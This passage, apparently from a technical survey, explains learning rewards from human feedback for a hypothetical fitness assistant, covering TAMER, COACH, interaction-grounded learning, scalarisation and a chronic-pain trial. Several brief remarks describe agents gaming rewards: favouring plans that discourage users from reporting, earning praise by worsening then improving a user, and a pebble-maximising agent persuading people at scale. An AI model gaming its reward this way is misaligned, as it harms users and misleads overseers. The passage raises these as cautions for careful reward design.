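Say the assistant predicts a grade of 0.2 for a swim, the user gives it 1, and α is 0.5. If the swim has a single feature with value 1, the prediction rises to 0.6. The assistant will then suggest swimming again unless it predicts a higher grade for something else. This is supervised learning, with the user's grade as the right answer.

TAMER looks only one step ahead, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. Knox and Stone justify this by assuming that an attentive trainer already considers the long-term effects of each action. If so, the trainer is forecasting, and the grade is a prejudgement in Silver and Sutton's sense even though it comes after the action. The method should work best where people can quickly see whether an action was good.

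The video game Tetris is such a case, because a badly placed block leaves a visible gap. Nine people, four of them without a computer science background, each trained a TAMER agent by pressing keys for good and bad moves. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. An earlier program that learned without human help needed 120 games to reach about 50. However, after thousands of games of practice, other programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, far more than the TAMER agents did.

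Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, found a smaller advantage in Mountain Car, where a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. Nineteen people trained agents, which on average did better than a standard algorithm for the first five attempts and about equally well afterwards. The algorithm had been tuned for its results after twenty attempts. In both tasks, human feedback mainly reduced the need for early practice, which is a burden for a fitness assistant.

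These results are old and come from small models. *Deep TAMER* replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, and *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that its agents outperformed the people who had trained them. This fits Lambert's point that people can recognise better work than they can produce. The survey also describes DQN-TAMER, which trains a TAMER agent and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent at the same time and takes a weighted average of their policies. A fitness assistant could use a similar arrangement to rely on a trainer's grades at first and on measured results later.

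### Feedback as a comparison with current behaviour

People's feedback on a given action changes as the learner improves, although a grade for that action should stay the same. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed this with another virtual dog. Participants learned that their dog was already bad, alright or good at reaching a target while avoiding forbidden squares, and watched it behave that way twice. The third time, every dog took the same route, which avoided the forbidden squares but was longer than necessary.

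The first step of this route earned praise or criticism depending on what the dog had done before. On a scale from −50 to 50, the step averaged 9.8 when the dog had been bad, −18.3 when it had been alright and −10.8 when it had been good.

Reinforcement learning already had a quantity that behaves somewhat like this, the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a now and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the value of the situation, as before. The advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s), or how much better a is than what the agent usually does.

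Suppose three plans have expected returns of 40, 44 and 48, and the assistant nearly always suggests the worst one. The middle plan then has an advantage of about 4. Once the assistant has learned to suggest the best plan nearly every time, the middle plan's advantage is about −4 and the best plan's is close to 0. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage will praise the middle plan early on, criticise it later, and gradually stop praising the best plan as the assistant learns to suggest it.

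MacGlashan and colleagues used this idea in an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It changes the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α h ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

θ stands for the adjustable settings of the policy π, and ∇π(a | s) is the direction in which to change them to make action a more likely. The division by π(a | s) compensates for the fact that common actions receive feedback more often. In similar algorithms a learned value function, the critic, supplies the number h, but here *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes the human as replacing it. If the assistant suggests three plans with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and the user praises the first with +1, a simple version with α at 0.5 changes the probabilities to about 32%, 27% and 41%.

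In the example of the user who praises only improvement, COACH makes the plan that raised satisfaction from 4 to 6 more likely whenever satisfaction is at 4. It gives the agent no incentive to lower the user's satisfaction again to earn more praise. But because silence leaves the agent's behavior unchanged, COACH also fails to correct an agent that lets satisfaction fall for some other reason.

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. A trainer with a game controller taught it five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. It also tended to forget what it had learned, and the researchers set up a test to show why. They praised the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw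 a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but it started driving after the trainer praised it once.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that TAMER predicts a grade of 5 for staying and 3 for driving. If a person then praises staying with a grade of 1, that is lower than the predicted 5, so with α at 0.6 the prediction for staying falls to 2.6 and the robot chooses to drive. Under COACH, praise always makes the praised action more likely.

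The evidence for COACH has some weaknesses. The robot had only one trainer, who was also an author of the paper. In the dog study, people's feedback only partly matched the advantage. The alright dog repeated its earlier behavior, so its advantage was about 0, yet it received the harshest feedback. The good dog got worse but received milder criticism, though the difference in feedback was not significant. A lack of progress seems to have annoyed participants, and the advantage does not capture that.

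Shah, Halpern and colleagues later showed in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) that COACH can settle on a poor policy even when the trainer's feedback follows the advantage. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for three kinds of feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) reports that a neural-network version, Deep COACH, learned from raw images in the video game Minecraft.

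### Matching the update to the question

Which of the three updates is right depends on the report. A pain score measures how much pain there was, and it makes sense to add up pain over time, subject to the problems with scales in the previous section. A report of "better" describes a change, so COACH seems a more natural choice. If a physiotherapist watches a user exercise and rates the movement, the rating grades something the physiotherapist can already see, which suits TAMER.

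Satisfaction is the difficult case, because users who have adapted to good weeks partly judge each new week against them. To that extent the score behaves like an advantage, and summing it penalises the assistant for having been good for a long time. The wording of the question can reduce this problem. Users asked "How was your week?" can choose their own comparison, while those asked "Was this week better than last week?" are reporting a change.

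A designer can also turn reported changes back into levels. If satisfaction starts at 4 and the user reports +2, 0 and 0, the running totals are 6, 6 and 6, and these can serve as rewards. But the user has to report declines too. If they report only improvements, weekly levels of 6, 4, 6 and 4 will be recorded as 6, 6, 8 and 8, and the assistant will seem to keep improving.

### Credit for late reports

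A report may arrive after the agent has done several other things. Suppose the assistant suggests a hill run on Thursday and a strength session on Friday. On Saturday the user rates how good their legs feel as 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. The assistant had predicted 5 for the run and 6 for the strength session.

In the 2009 version of TAMER, Knox and Stone divide the credit by a delay distribution, which gives the probability that the feedback refers to each earlier action. Say the probability is 0.3 for yesterday's suggestion and 0.7 for the one before. With α at 0.5, the update works as follows:

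combined prediction = 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.3

error = 3 − 5.3 = −2.3

strength session: 6 + 0.5 × (−2.3) × 0.3 ≈ 5.66

hill run: 5 + 0.5 × (−2.3) × 0.7 ≈ 4.20

The assistant attributes more of the soreness to the run because the designer expected most soreness to appear after two days. If the strength session was the cause, the assistant has learned mostly the wrong thing. Such errors can even out over many weeks if the assistant sometimes suggests one activity without the other. If it always suggests them together, it can't separate their effects, however many reports it receives.

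Knox and Stone designed this for much shorter delays. In Mountain Car the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds. Using psychologists' measurements of human reaction time, they assumed that a trainer's key press referred to something from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. The delay between a run and sore legs differs between people and exercises. Both sessions may also have contributed to the same soreness, whereas TAMER assumes that each piece of feedback has a single target. Knox and Stone left tasks with delayed results for future work.

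COACH handles delay with an eligibility trace, a record of recent actions that fades by a factor λ at every step. The robot used two traces, one with λ at 0.95 and one at 0.9999. In the first, an action from one second earlier received about a fifth of the weight of the latest one, while in the second, an action from a minute earlier still received about 83%. The trainer's +1 and −1 buttons used the faster-fading trace and the +4 button used the slower one, so a single press of +4 could reinforce a whole sequence of actions.

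A third way uses the value function from the first formula and needs no delay distribution. If hill runs usually lead to sore legs two days later, the agent gradually lowers its value for the situation on Friday, then for the run on Thursday. For this to work, the agent's description of Friday must include the previous day's hill run.

### Missing reports and when to ask

TAMER and COACH leave the policy unchanged when no feedback arrives. Knox and Stone reason that a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be content with what the agent has learned. In the Tetris experiment, feedback dropped sharply after the third game, and most trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth because they did not think the agent could get any better. If the agent had added up feedback and counted silence as 0, its reward would have collapsed just as it was playing best.

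The effect of storing a missing answer as 0 also depends on the reward. If the reward is a satisfaction score from 0 to 10, the missing answer looks like the worst possible week. If the reward is the negative of the pain score, it looks like a week without pain, so the agent is rewarded for suggesting plans that leave the user not feeling like answering.

Leaving out the missing weeks is safer, but it biases the average if people skip the question for reasons related to their answer. Suppose a user's satisfaction is 8 in six good weeks and 3 in four bad weeks, and the user answers after every good week but only one of the bad ones. The mean of the reports is about 7.3, while the true mean is 6. If the assistant knew that this user answers after only a quarter of bad weeks, it could count the one low report four times and recover the true mean. It would have to estimate that fraction from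 other evidence, such as sleep data from weeks with and without reports, and the estimate could easily be wrong.

Silence can also be informative. SABL, an algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues discuss, can learn how often a particular trainer gives praise or criticism. Suppose good and bad suggestions are equally common, and one user praises 60% of good suggestions and criticises 20% of bad ones. This user is silent after 40% of good suggestions and 80% of bad ones, so after a silence the chance that the suggestion was good is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or one third. Another user praises only 10% of good suggestions but criticises 70% of bad ones, so after a silence from this user, the chance that the suggestion was good is 75%. Both calculations assume that the user saw the suggestion.

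When a report is missing, the assistant can ask for it. A reasonable rule is to ask when the answer could improve its next choice enough to be worth the interruption. Suppose the user followed plan B last week but sent no score. The assistant expects a satisfaction of 7 from plan A and thinks plan B was equally likely to have been a 5 or an 8. Without an answer, it chooses plan A. With an answer, it can switch to plan B if the score was an 8, which raises the satisfaction it expects to 7.5. If plan B could only have been a 5 or a 6, the assistant would choose plan A whatever the answer, so asking would only annoy the user.

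An assistant that asks only when it is unsure will not detect that its confident predictions have gone out of date, so it should also ask some questions at fixed or random times. Designers may also get more feedback without asking for it. Knox and Stone's 2014 article mentions an experiment in which showing trainers the agent's confidence or its performance so far changed how much feedback they gave.

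### Reactions with no agreed meaning

All the methods so far assume that it is clear which feedback is positive, but often it isn't. A user may open an article, close it after ten seconds and share it with a friend, without ever saying whether they liked it. Recommender systems, which choose what to show people, usually give each kind of implicit feedback a fixed weight, so a share might count more than a click. But people react differently. Microsoft Research (2023) gives the example of older adults, who click on clickbait more often than others. If clicks are the reward, the system will show older adults more clickbait, and they will probably enjoy the service less.

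Xie and colleagues set out a more general approach in *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021). In each round, the agent sees a context x, such as the user and the time of day, and takes an action a. The action produces a reward r, which is 0 or 1, and a reaction y. The agent observes y but never r, and its goal is to find the policy with the highest average r.

This is impossible without further assumptions, as *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) points out. The original method assumes that the reaction depends only on the hidden reward, so everyone who is pleased reacts in the same way to everything. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) lets the reaction depend on the action as well. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2022) introduced a personalised version, IGL-P, which lets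 the reaction depend on the user instead of the action. Its central assumption is that two people may show pleasure differently, but each shows it in the same way for all content.

The agent then learns to guess, from the user and the reaction, which item it had shown. Researchers call this inverse kinematics. Suppose it shows a user one of four articles at random, and the user likes only the one about cycling. This user shares 80% of the articles they like and 5% of the others, and clicks on half of all articles whether they like them or not. Before any reaction, the chance that the article was the one about cycling is 25%. After a share it is

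(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.05) ≈ 84%

After a click, the agent's chance of guessing the article is still 25%. By assumption, this user's reaction depends on the article only through their satisfaction, so any reaction that helps the agent guess the article must carry information about satisfaction. The agent can therefore learn about this user's satisfaction from shares but not from clicks. Another user might never share anything but might finish articles only when pleased, and the agent could learn that too.

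The guess does not show whether the user was pleased or annoyed, because the numbers would be the same if the user hated the cycling article and shared it to complain. IGL-P therefore also assumes that rewards are rare when the agent acts at random, and that the system has some interactions it knows were negative, for example because the user pressed a dislike button. The agent can then treat a revealing reaction as positive unless it resembles the known negative ones. It can also distinguish dislike from indifference, which the original method could not do with its two reward values.

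Microsoft tested IGL-P in two simulations and one product. In one simulation, built from public reactions to news posts on Facebook, it performed consistently across groups of users with different habits. In Windows Spotlight, which recommends images to millions of people, it did better than a reward engineers designed by hand. Microsoft's summary gives no figures for the improvement, and the company was testing its own method. The 2024 paper adds a guarantee for algorithms of this type. The total reward they lose compared with the best policy grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

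A fitness assistant would have trouble meeting these assumptions. The user might skip a run because of rain and a swim because of a sore shoulder, so skipping would not mean the same thing for every activity. The rounds in the original method are independent, but a hard session this week affects what the user can do next week. Choosing exercises at random is also riskier than choosing articles at random, because it could injure someone.

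### Pulse and brain signals as reward

Body sensors can supply feedback continuously, without the person having to report anything. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) trained a reward function on measurements of people's pulse, which changes when they are frightened. An agent that used this reward in a driving simulator learned faster and had fewer collisions during training. The reward is useful for avoiding danger, but the pulse also rises during healthy exercise, so a fitness assistant that learned to avoid every rise would discourage exercise.

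Brain signals can be tied more closely to a particular action. When a person notices an error, their brain produces a characteristic electrical response, which electrodes on the scalp can pick up. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) describes an experiment in which a robot arm with seven joints had to reach past obstacles. A classifier trained in advance detected the error responses, and the researchers used them to adjust the robot's reward. The robot learned faster than it did with reward for success alone. Its final success rate was sometimes higher too, depending on how much weight the brain signals received.

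People produce these responses involuntarily, so the agent does not have to interrupt them. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) points out that most earlier systems reduced the signal to "error" or "no error", which loses information about how certain the detection was. Many also needed calibration for each user. An error response shows only that the person thinks something has gone wrong, so for a treatment whose effects take weeks to appear, it would be another early judgement.

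## Combining one person's signals into a single reward

The fitness assistant has six signals but can learn from only one reward, so the designer needs a rule to combine them into one number. Researchers call this scalarisation. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the rule a scalarisation function or utility function, and defines it as a mapping from a policy's values on several objectives to a single value.

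The designer can write the rule for combining the signals by hand or, as Silver and Sutton propose, let a system adjust it in response to the user's satisfaction. But if the rule is a weighted sum, adjusting the weights may never produce what the user wants.

### Five rules for two scores

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only two scores from 0 to 10, fitness and comfort, and comfort is 10 minus the pain score. The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

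reward = w₁ × fitness + w₂ × comfort

This assumes a fixed exchange rate between fitness and comfort. With weights of 0.3 for fitness and 0.6 for comfort, two extra points of fitness make up for one lost point of comfort, whether pain rises from 0 to 1 or from 9 to 10. The weights also depend on the units. If the designer replaces the fitness score with a raw step count and keeps the weights, 10,000 steps will outweigh any pain the user reports.

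A threshold, or constraint, drops the exchange rate:

maximise fitness, subject to pain ≤ 6

No gain in fitness is large enough to justify a pain score above 6. Scores up to 6 don't reduce the reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer a score of 2 to one of 6.

A lexicographic order ranks plans the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. If comfort comes first, the agent picks the most comfortable plan and looks at fitness only to break ties. Even the smallest loss of comfort outweighs any gain in fitness. If the agent measured comfort to three decimal places, ties would almost never happen, so fitness would rarely affect its choice.

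The minimum looks only at the worse score:

reward = min(fitness, comfort)

Under this rule, raising the better score does not increase the reward. The rule also assumes that a 4 for fitness is as bad as a 4 for comfort, which is questionable when the fitness score comes from a watch and the comfort score from the user.

The product falls between the weighted sum and the minimum:

reward = fitness × comfort

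It trades the scores in proportion, so doubling fitness makes up for halving comfort. A zero on either scale makes the whole reward zero.

### Three plans and a compromise that no weights select

Suppose the assistant can choose among three weekly plans. Plan A scores 9 for fitness and 1 for comfort, plan B scores 4 for both, and plan C scores 1 for fitness and 9 for comfort.

| Rule | A (9, 1) | B (4, 4) | C (1, 9) | Choice |
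|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.7 on fitness and 0.3 on comfort | 6.6 | 4 | 3.4 | A |
| Weighted sum, 0.5 on each | 5 | 4 | 5 | A or C |
| Weighted sum, 0.3 on fitness and 0.7 on comfort | 3.4 | 4 | 6.6 | C |
| Most fitness with pain at most 6 | not allowed | 4 | 1 | B |
| Comfort first, fitness to break ties | 1 | 4 | 9 | C |
| Minimum | 1 | 4 | 1 | B |
| Product | 9 | 16 | 9 | B |

Other weights would not help plan B. If fitness has weight w and comfort has weight 1 − w, the three totals are

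A: 1 + 8w  B: 4  C: 9 − 8w

Plan A beats plan B whenever w is above 3/8, and plan C beats plan B whenever w is below 5/8. Every w meets at least one of these conditions, so no choice of w makes plan B the best. On a graph with fitness on one axis and comfort on the other, B lies below the straight line from A to C, which passes through (5, 5). A weighted sum can never choose a point below a line joining two other plans. If plan B scored 6 for both, it would lie above the line, and equal weights would choose it.

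This makes a weighted sum hard to tune. Suppose the designer starts with a weight of 0.7 on fitness and the user complains of pain. Lowering the weight to 0.6 or 0.55 changes nothing, but just below 0.5 the assistant jumps from the hardest plan to the easiest. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes designers adjusting a reward, observing the behaviour, and repeating this until the behaviour seems acceptable. It calls this "semi-blind" because the designer sees only the policies that the attempted rewards produce.

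Plan B scores highest on both the minimum and the product because both favor balanced scores. But both results depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If the fitness scores ran from 10 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, plan C would score highest on both.

### Single weeks, whole programmes and averages

Rejecting plan B may not be a mistake, because a user who alternates between A and C averages 5 on both scores, compared with 4 on both under B. But that user never has a moderate week. The designer should decide when to apply the rule based on whether this matters to the user.

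Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, distinguish three possibilities. Let u be the rule, Rₜ the scores in week t, G the total scores over a whole programme, and E the average over everything that might happen. The agent can maximise any of these:

weekly utilities, added up = E[Σ γᵗ u(Rₜ)]

average utility of a programme = E[u(G)]

utility of the average programme = u(E[G])

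For a weighted sum all three lead to the same policy. For the product they can disagree, as an eight-week programme without discounting shows:

| | B every week | A and C in alternate weeks | Coin toss, then A or C for all eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly products, added up | 128 | 72 | 72 |
| Product of the programme's totals, averaged | 1,024 | 1,600 | 576 |
| Product of the average totals | 1,024 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

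A user who wants every week to be bearable should have plan B, but one who judges the programme as a whole may be happier alternating. The coin toss looks good only in the bottom row, where eight exhausting weeks for half of users cancel out eight idle weeks for the other half. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a starker example that also uses a product. One policy has the higher average on both objectives, yet its product is zero in every run.

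Averages make little sense for one person's treatment. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) points out that each patient cares about their own balance of cure and side effects, whatever the average patient experiences. Averages suit a company that processes thousands of videos a day and cares about its typical power use and speed, an example from Mertens and colleagues.

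Judging a whole programme makes learning harder. The best next plan depends on the totals so far, so the agent has to keep track of them. For example, after four weeks of plan A, switching to plan C raises the product of the totals most, but after four weeks of plan C, plan A is better. The agent also cannot add up weekly rewards, as the methods in the first section do, because the product of two totals is not the sum of the weekly products.

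A single problem may need all three calculations. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a firm that assigns three workers to three tasks involving toxic substances. Apart from random variation, a worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by 1 minus the worker's skill. The most skilled worker, with a skill of 0.75, gets 70 × 0.25 = 17.5 units a day from the most toxic task. That is below 25, the midpoint of the curve that converts a daily dose into harm. But after 30 days the worker has accumulated 525 units, well above 400, the midpoint of the monthly curve. If the next most skilled worker takes over for a day, they get 28 units, which is above the daily midpoint. Mertens and colleagues report that schedules designed for a single timescale differ from one another and from a schedule that considers every timescale. They argue that the field lacks methods for the combined problem.

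A fitness assistant has a similar problem, since a pain score of 9 is bad even for one day, while moderate fatigue becomes serious after a month.

### The dispute over a single number

All these rules produce a single number. Sutton has long argued that such a number can express whatever we mean by goals and purposes. Under his reward hypothesis, these can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal.

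*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) is the earlier paper by Silver and Sutton mentioned in the first section. It makes a different claim, that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In its example, a squirrel that only minimises hunger still needs to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. One could accept this and still doubt that a single reward can capture what a particular user wants from a fitness plan.

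Silver and colleagues write that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and that people can supply rewards through questionnaires. They regard learning with several objectives as a special case whose solutions will not usually apply to the general problem.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that this is backwards, because a single reward is just a list of rewards with one entry, so methods for lists also cover the single case. They add that no weighted sum can select some compromises, such as plan B, and that no single number can represent a lexicographic order. They also argue that animals have several drives that work on different timescales, since pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days.

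The point about compromises is correct but is a weaker objection than it seems. The minimum and the product are also single numbers, and an agent that receives the product as its weekly reward will choose plan B. The example is an argument against adding up the signals with fixed weights, but Silver and colleagues do not limit rewards to weighted sums. The point about lexicographic order depends on the scale. If comfort and fitness are whole numbers from 0 to 10, then 11 × comfort + fitness ranks single weeks exactly as a lexicographic order would. If comfort can take any value, this no longer works, because no weight is large enough to make every tiny difference in comfort outweigh fitness.

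Their practical argument seems stronger. If the assistant learns separate estimates of fitness and comfort for each plan, it can adjust at once when the user enters a race and starts to care more about fitness. An agent trained only on the combined reward would have to learn again. Separate estimates also make decisions easier to explain. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that breaks a vase. From one combined value, its designers learn only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. Separate values might show them that swerving would have made a collision with the family dog 0.5% more likely, and they could then decide whether the robot had given the right weight to the dog's safety.

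Vamplew and colleagues also consider it dangerous for a powerful agent to maximise one simple reward without limit. Silver and colleagues describe an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles that might learn to persuade people, use vehicles and build a corporation. They offer this as a route to general intelligence, but Vamplew and colleagues liken it to the hypothetical machine that turns everything into paperclips. Adding safety and ethics as further objectives could help, but the agent still has to choose one action, so it needs a rule for weighing safety against collecting pebbles. Keeping the objectives separate therefore only postpones scalarisation, though it lets people inspect how it is done.

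### When a single reward can express a goal

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what must be true of a goal for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. They treated a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They proved that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, and the fifth, which Bowling and colleagues added, is about time.

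Completeness requires that, for any two histories, the user either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A user who can't decide isn't necessarily indifferent. Suppose they can't choose between a painful plan that would let them hike with their daughter and a gentle one that would not. If they were indifferent, they should prefer a slightly less painful version of the hiking plan to the gentle one. If they still can't choose, they are neither indifferent nor in favor of one plan, and a designer who writes a reward has to invent a preference for them.

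Transitivity rules out preferences that go round in a circle. A user might compare nine plans, each with 1,000 more steps a day and half a point more pain than the one before. They don't notice half a point, so they prefer each plan to the previous one. But the ninth plan has four points more pain than the first, and they would rather have the first. No reward can fit these preferences, because it would have to increase from each plan to the next and still be lower for the ninth than for the first.

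Under independence, a chance event that affects both options equally doesn't change which one a person prefers. Suppose a user wants as much fitness as possible, as long as pain averages no more than 6. Plan A has a pain score of 9, so they choose plan B, which has 6. Now suppose bad weather forces them onto plan C, with a pain score of 1, in half of all weeks. If they follow plan A in the other weeks, pain averages 5 and fitness averages 5. If they follow plan B, pain averages 3.5 and fitness averages 2.5. Both plans now meet the limit, so the user switches to plan A for its higher fitness. A limit on average pain is an ordinary thing to want, but it violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show the same reversal in a small artificial environment.

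A strict limit on every week's pain breaks continuity instead. Continuity requires that if the user ranks three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. For example, if pain must never exceed 6, the user ranks a pleasant plan (fitness 6, pain 5) above plan B (fitness 4, pain 6), and plan B above plan A (pain 9). Even a one-in-a-million chance of plan A makes a gamble between the pleasant plan and plan A worse than plan B. Without that chance, the user gets the pleasant plan for certain, which is better than plan B, so no gamble is exactly as good as plan B.

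Most people who say "never" probably don't mean it this strictly, since any exercise carries some risk of injury. Suppose the user would accept at most a 1% chance of plan A in return for the pleasant plan, and that the two acceptable plans are worth their fitness scores, 6 and 4. The value z of plan A then follows from

0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × z = 4

which gives z = −194. A large penalty can therefore do the work of a threshold, provided the designer asks about risks as well as limits.

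The condition about time has the name temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same week in front of two possible futures never reverses the user's preference between them. The week may only make the preference weaker, by a factor γ that can depend on what happened that week. If all five conditions hold, the utility of a history that begins with week t and continues with h is

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

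This is almost the return from the first section, except that the discount factor can vary.

Suppose a user wants to run one day and swim the next, in either order. They prefer a swim after a run and a run after a swim, so the first day's activity reverses their preference for the second. No reward based only on the current day's activity can express this. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that such tasks exist, and Bowling and colleagues trace one type of example to this reversal. The designer can fix the problem here fairly simply by adding yesterday's activity to the reward function's inputs. A fatigue score may serve the same purpose, because it distinguishes a hard week for a tired user from a hard week for a rested one.

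Psychologists have found that people's choices violate expected utility theory in many ways. Bowling and colleagues answer that a person's goals can be rational even if their behaviour isn't. This helps a designer less, because the assistant has to learn those goals from what the same person says and does. The theorem establishes that a reward exists for consistent preferences, but many different rewards will fit a year of weekly reports.

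### Reward for getting closer to a desired state

With only the four conditions from von Neumann and Morgenstern, a designer can still define reward as the change in utility after each step, though computing it may require the whole history. A theory of animal motivation uses a reward of this form. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the fact that animals keep quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar near a desired level, the setpoint. They define drive as the distance from all the setpoints together:

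D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of quantity i, hᵢ* is its setpoint, and H is the list of current levels. The constants n and m control how strongly large deviations count. As Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) note in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, D is the ordinary straight-line distance when both are 2. The reward is the reduction in drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

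Suppose the fitness assistant uses this formula with a setpoint of 3 for fatigue, since a little tiredness is normal for someone who exercises, and 0 for pain. The user's fatigue is at 7 and their pain is at 3, so the drive is √(4² + 3²) = 5. A rest day that lowers fatigue to 3 and leaves pain unchanged reduces the drive to 3 and earns a reward of 2. A run that raises fatigue to 9 and leaves pain unchanged increases the drive to about 6.7 and gives a reward of about −1.7.

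Rest earns reward here only because the user is too tired. If fatigue were already 3 and pain 0, a rest day that lowered fatigue to 1 would earn −2. A weighted sum with a fixed penalty for fatigue would keep rewarding rest until the user stopped exercising altogether.

The constants also determine which complaint matters most. With n at 4 and m at 2, suppose pain is 4 points from its setpoint and fatigue is 2 points from its setpoint. Reducing pain by 2 points earns a reward of about 10.8, while the same reduction in fatigue earns about 0.5. The formula therefore behaves somewhat like the minimum, because the agent earns the most by improving whichever signal is furthest from its setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin use this feature to explain why hunger makes animals less interested in unrelated rewards.

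Rewarding change caused trouble in the previous section, where an agent could earn praise by making a user worse and then better again. Homeostatic reward avoids this by subtracting as much for a decline as it adds for the matching recovery. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, for any path that ends at the setpoint,

total discounted reward = initial drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive along the way

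As long as γ is below 1, maximising the reward is the same as minimising the discounted deviations. For example, suppose one plan takes the user's drive from 5 to 2 to 0, and another takes it from 5 to 9 to 0. With γ at 0.9, the first plan earns 4.8 and the second earns 4.1. With γ at 1, both earn 5 because the total depends only on the starting and final drive, so the agent has no reason to spare the user the rise to 9.

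The agent may still accept a temporary increase in drive if it prevents a larger one later. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin reproduce in simulation, animals repeatedly received a warning signal followed by alcohol, which lowers body temperature. They learned to raise their temperature as soon as the signal appeared. A fitness assistant might similarly suggest sleeping longer before a tiring trip, even if the user feels rested.

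Adding other signals to the reward can change the setpoint the agent acts on. Keramati and Gutkin model tasty food by adding a bonus T to the reward, regardless of what the animal needs. When drive is the squared distance from the setpoint on a single scale, the bonus has the same effect as moving the setpoint by T / (2K), where K is the change each portion produces. Suppose the fatigue setpoint is 3 and each rest day lowers a user's fatigue by 2 points. If the designer adds a satisfaction bonus of 4 for each rest day because the user enjoys them, the agent will behave as if the setpoint were 2. Whether that is an error depends on whether 3 was the right setpoint.

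Keramati and Gutkin developed the theory to explain animal behaviour and compared its simulations with animal experiments, so their results are not evidence that the formula works with people's fatigue scores. They say the theory covers only rewards with a corresponding system of bodily regulation, and leave social rewards and novelty to future work. The theory fits fatigue and sleep better than getting stronger, because the user may not have a level of strength at which they want to stop.

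## Pain, fatigue and activity as rewards in health studies

Between 2017 and 2020, the health researcher John Piette and his colleagues let a learning system decide how much therapy people with chronic back pain should get each week. Its reward was a weighted sum of step counts and reported pain. The results appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2022. Gajane, Newman and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Investigating Gender Fairness in Machine Learning-driven Personalized Care for Chronic Pain* (2024) and called the study the largest of its kind published by then.

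### Therapy for chronic back pain

Cognitive behavioural therapy for pain teaches people skills such as relaxation and pacing, so that pain disrupts their lives less. A standard course takes ten weekly sessions, and there are too few therapists to offer it to everyone. Patients in the learning group got an automated phone call every day and used the keypad to enter their pedometer reading and answer questions about pain, sleep and practice. Each week the system chose whether each patient would get a recorded message from the therapist, a 15-minute call or a 45-minute call.

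Gajane and colleagues describe the reward, which amounts to

reward = step score + pain score − session cost

The step score and the pain score each run from 0 to 0.5. The step score depends on the change in the patient's steps. The pain score averages the answers to two questions about how much pain interfered with the patient's life, presumably reversed so that less interference gives a higher score. The cost is 0 for a recorded message, 0.02 for a short call and 0.06 for a long one.

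Even small costs can change which option the system chooses. If a long call and a recorded message would lead to the same number of steps, the long call has to improve the pain score by 0.06 more than the message to be worth choosing. That is 12% of the score's range, or 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Gajane and colleagues warn that an extreme cost term could completely determine the system's choices.

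The trial's protocol, *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016), based the reward on step counts alone because they were an objective measure of physical function and a direct target of the therapy. The system would have used reports of pain only to help predict which session would work. The researchers planned to examine a combined reward after the trial, but the trial itself ended up using one. Even the step counts were self-reported, since patients entered them themselves.

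The learning algorithm was LinUCB, which solves what researchers call a contextual bandit problem. The system sees some facts about the patient, chooses an action and observes the reward for that action only. LinUCB chooses the session a with the highest value of

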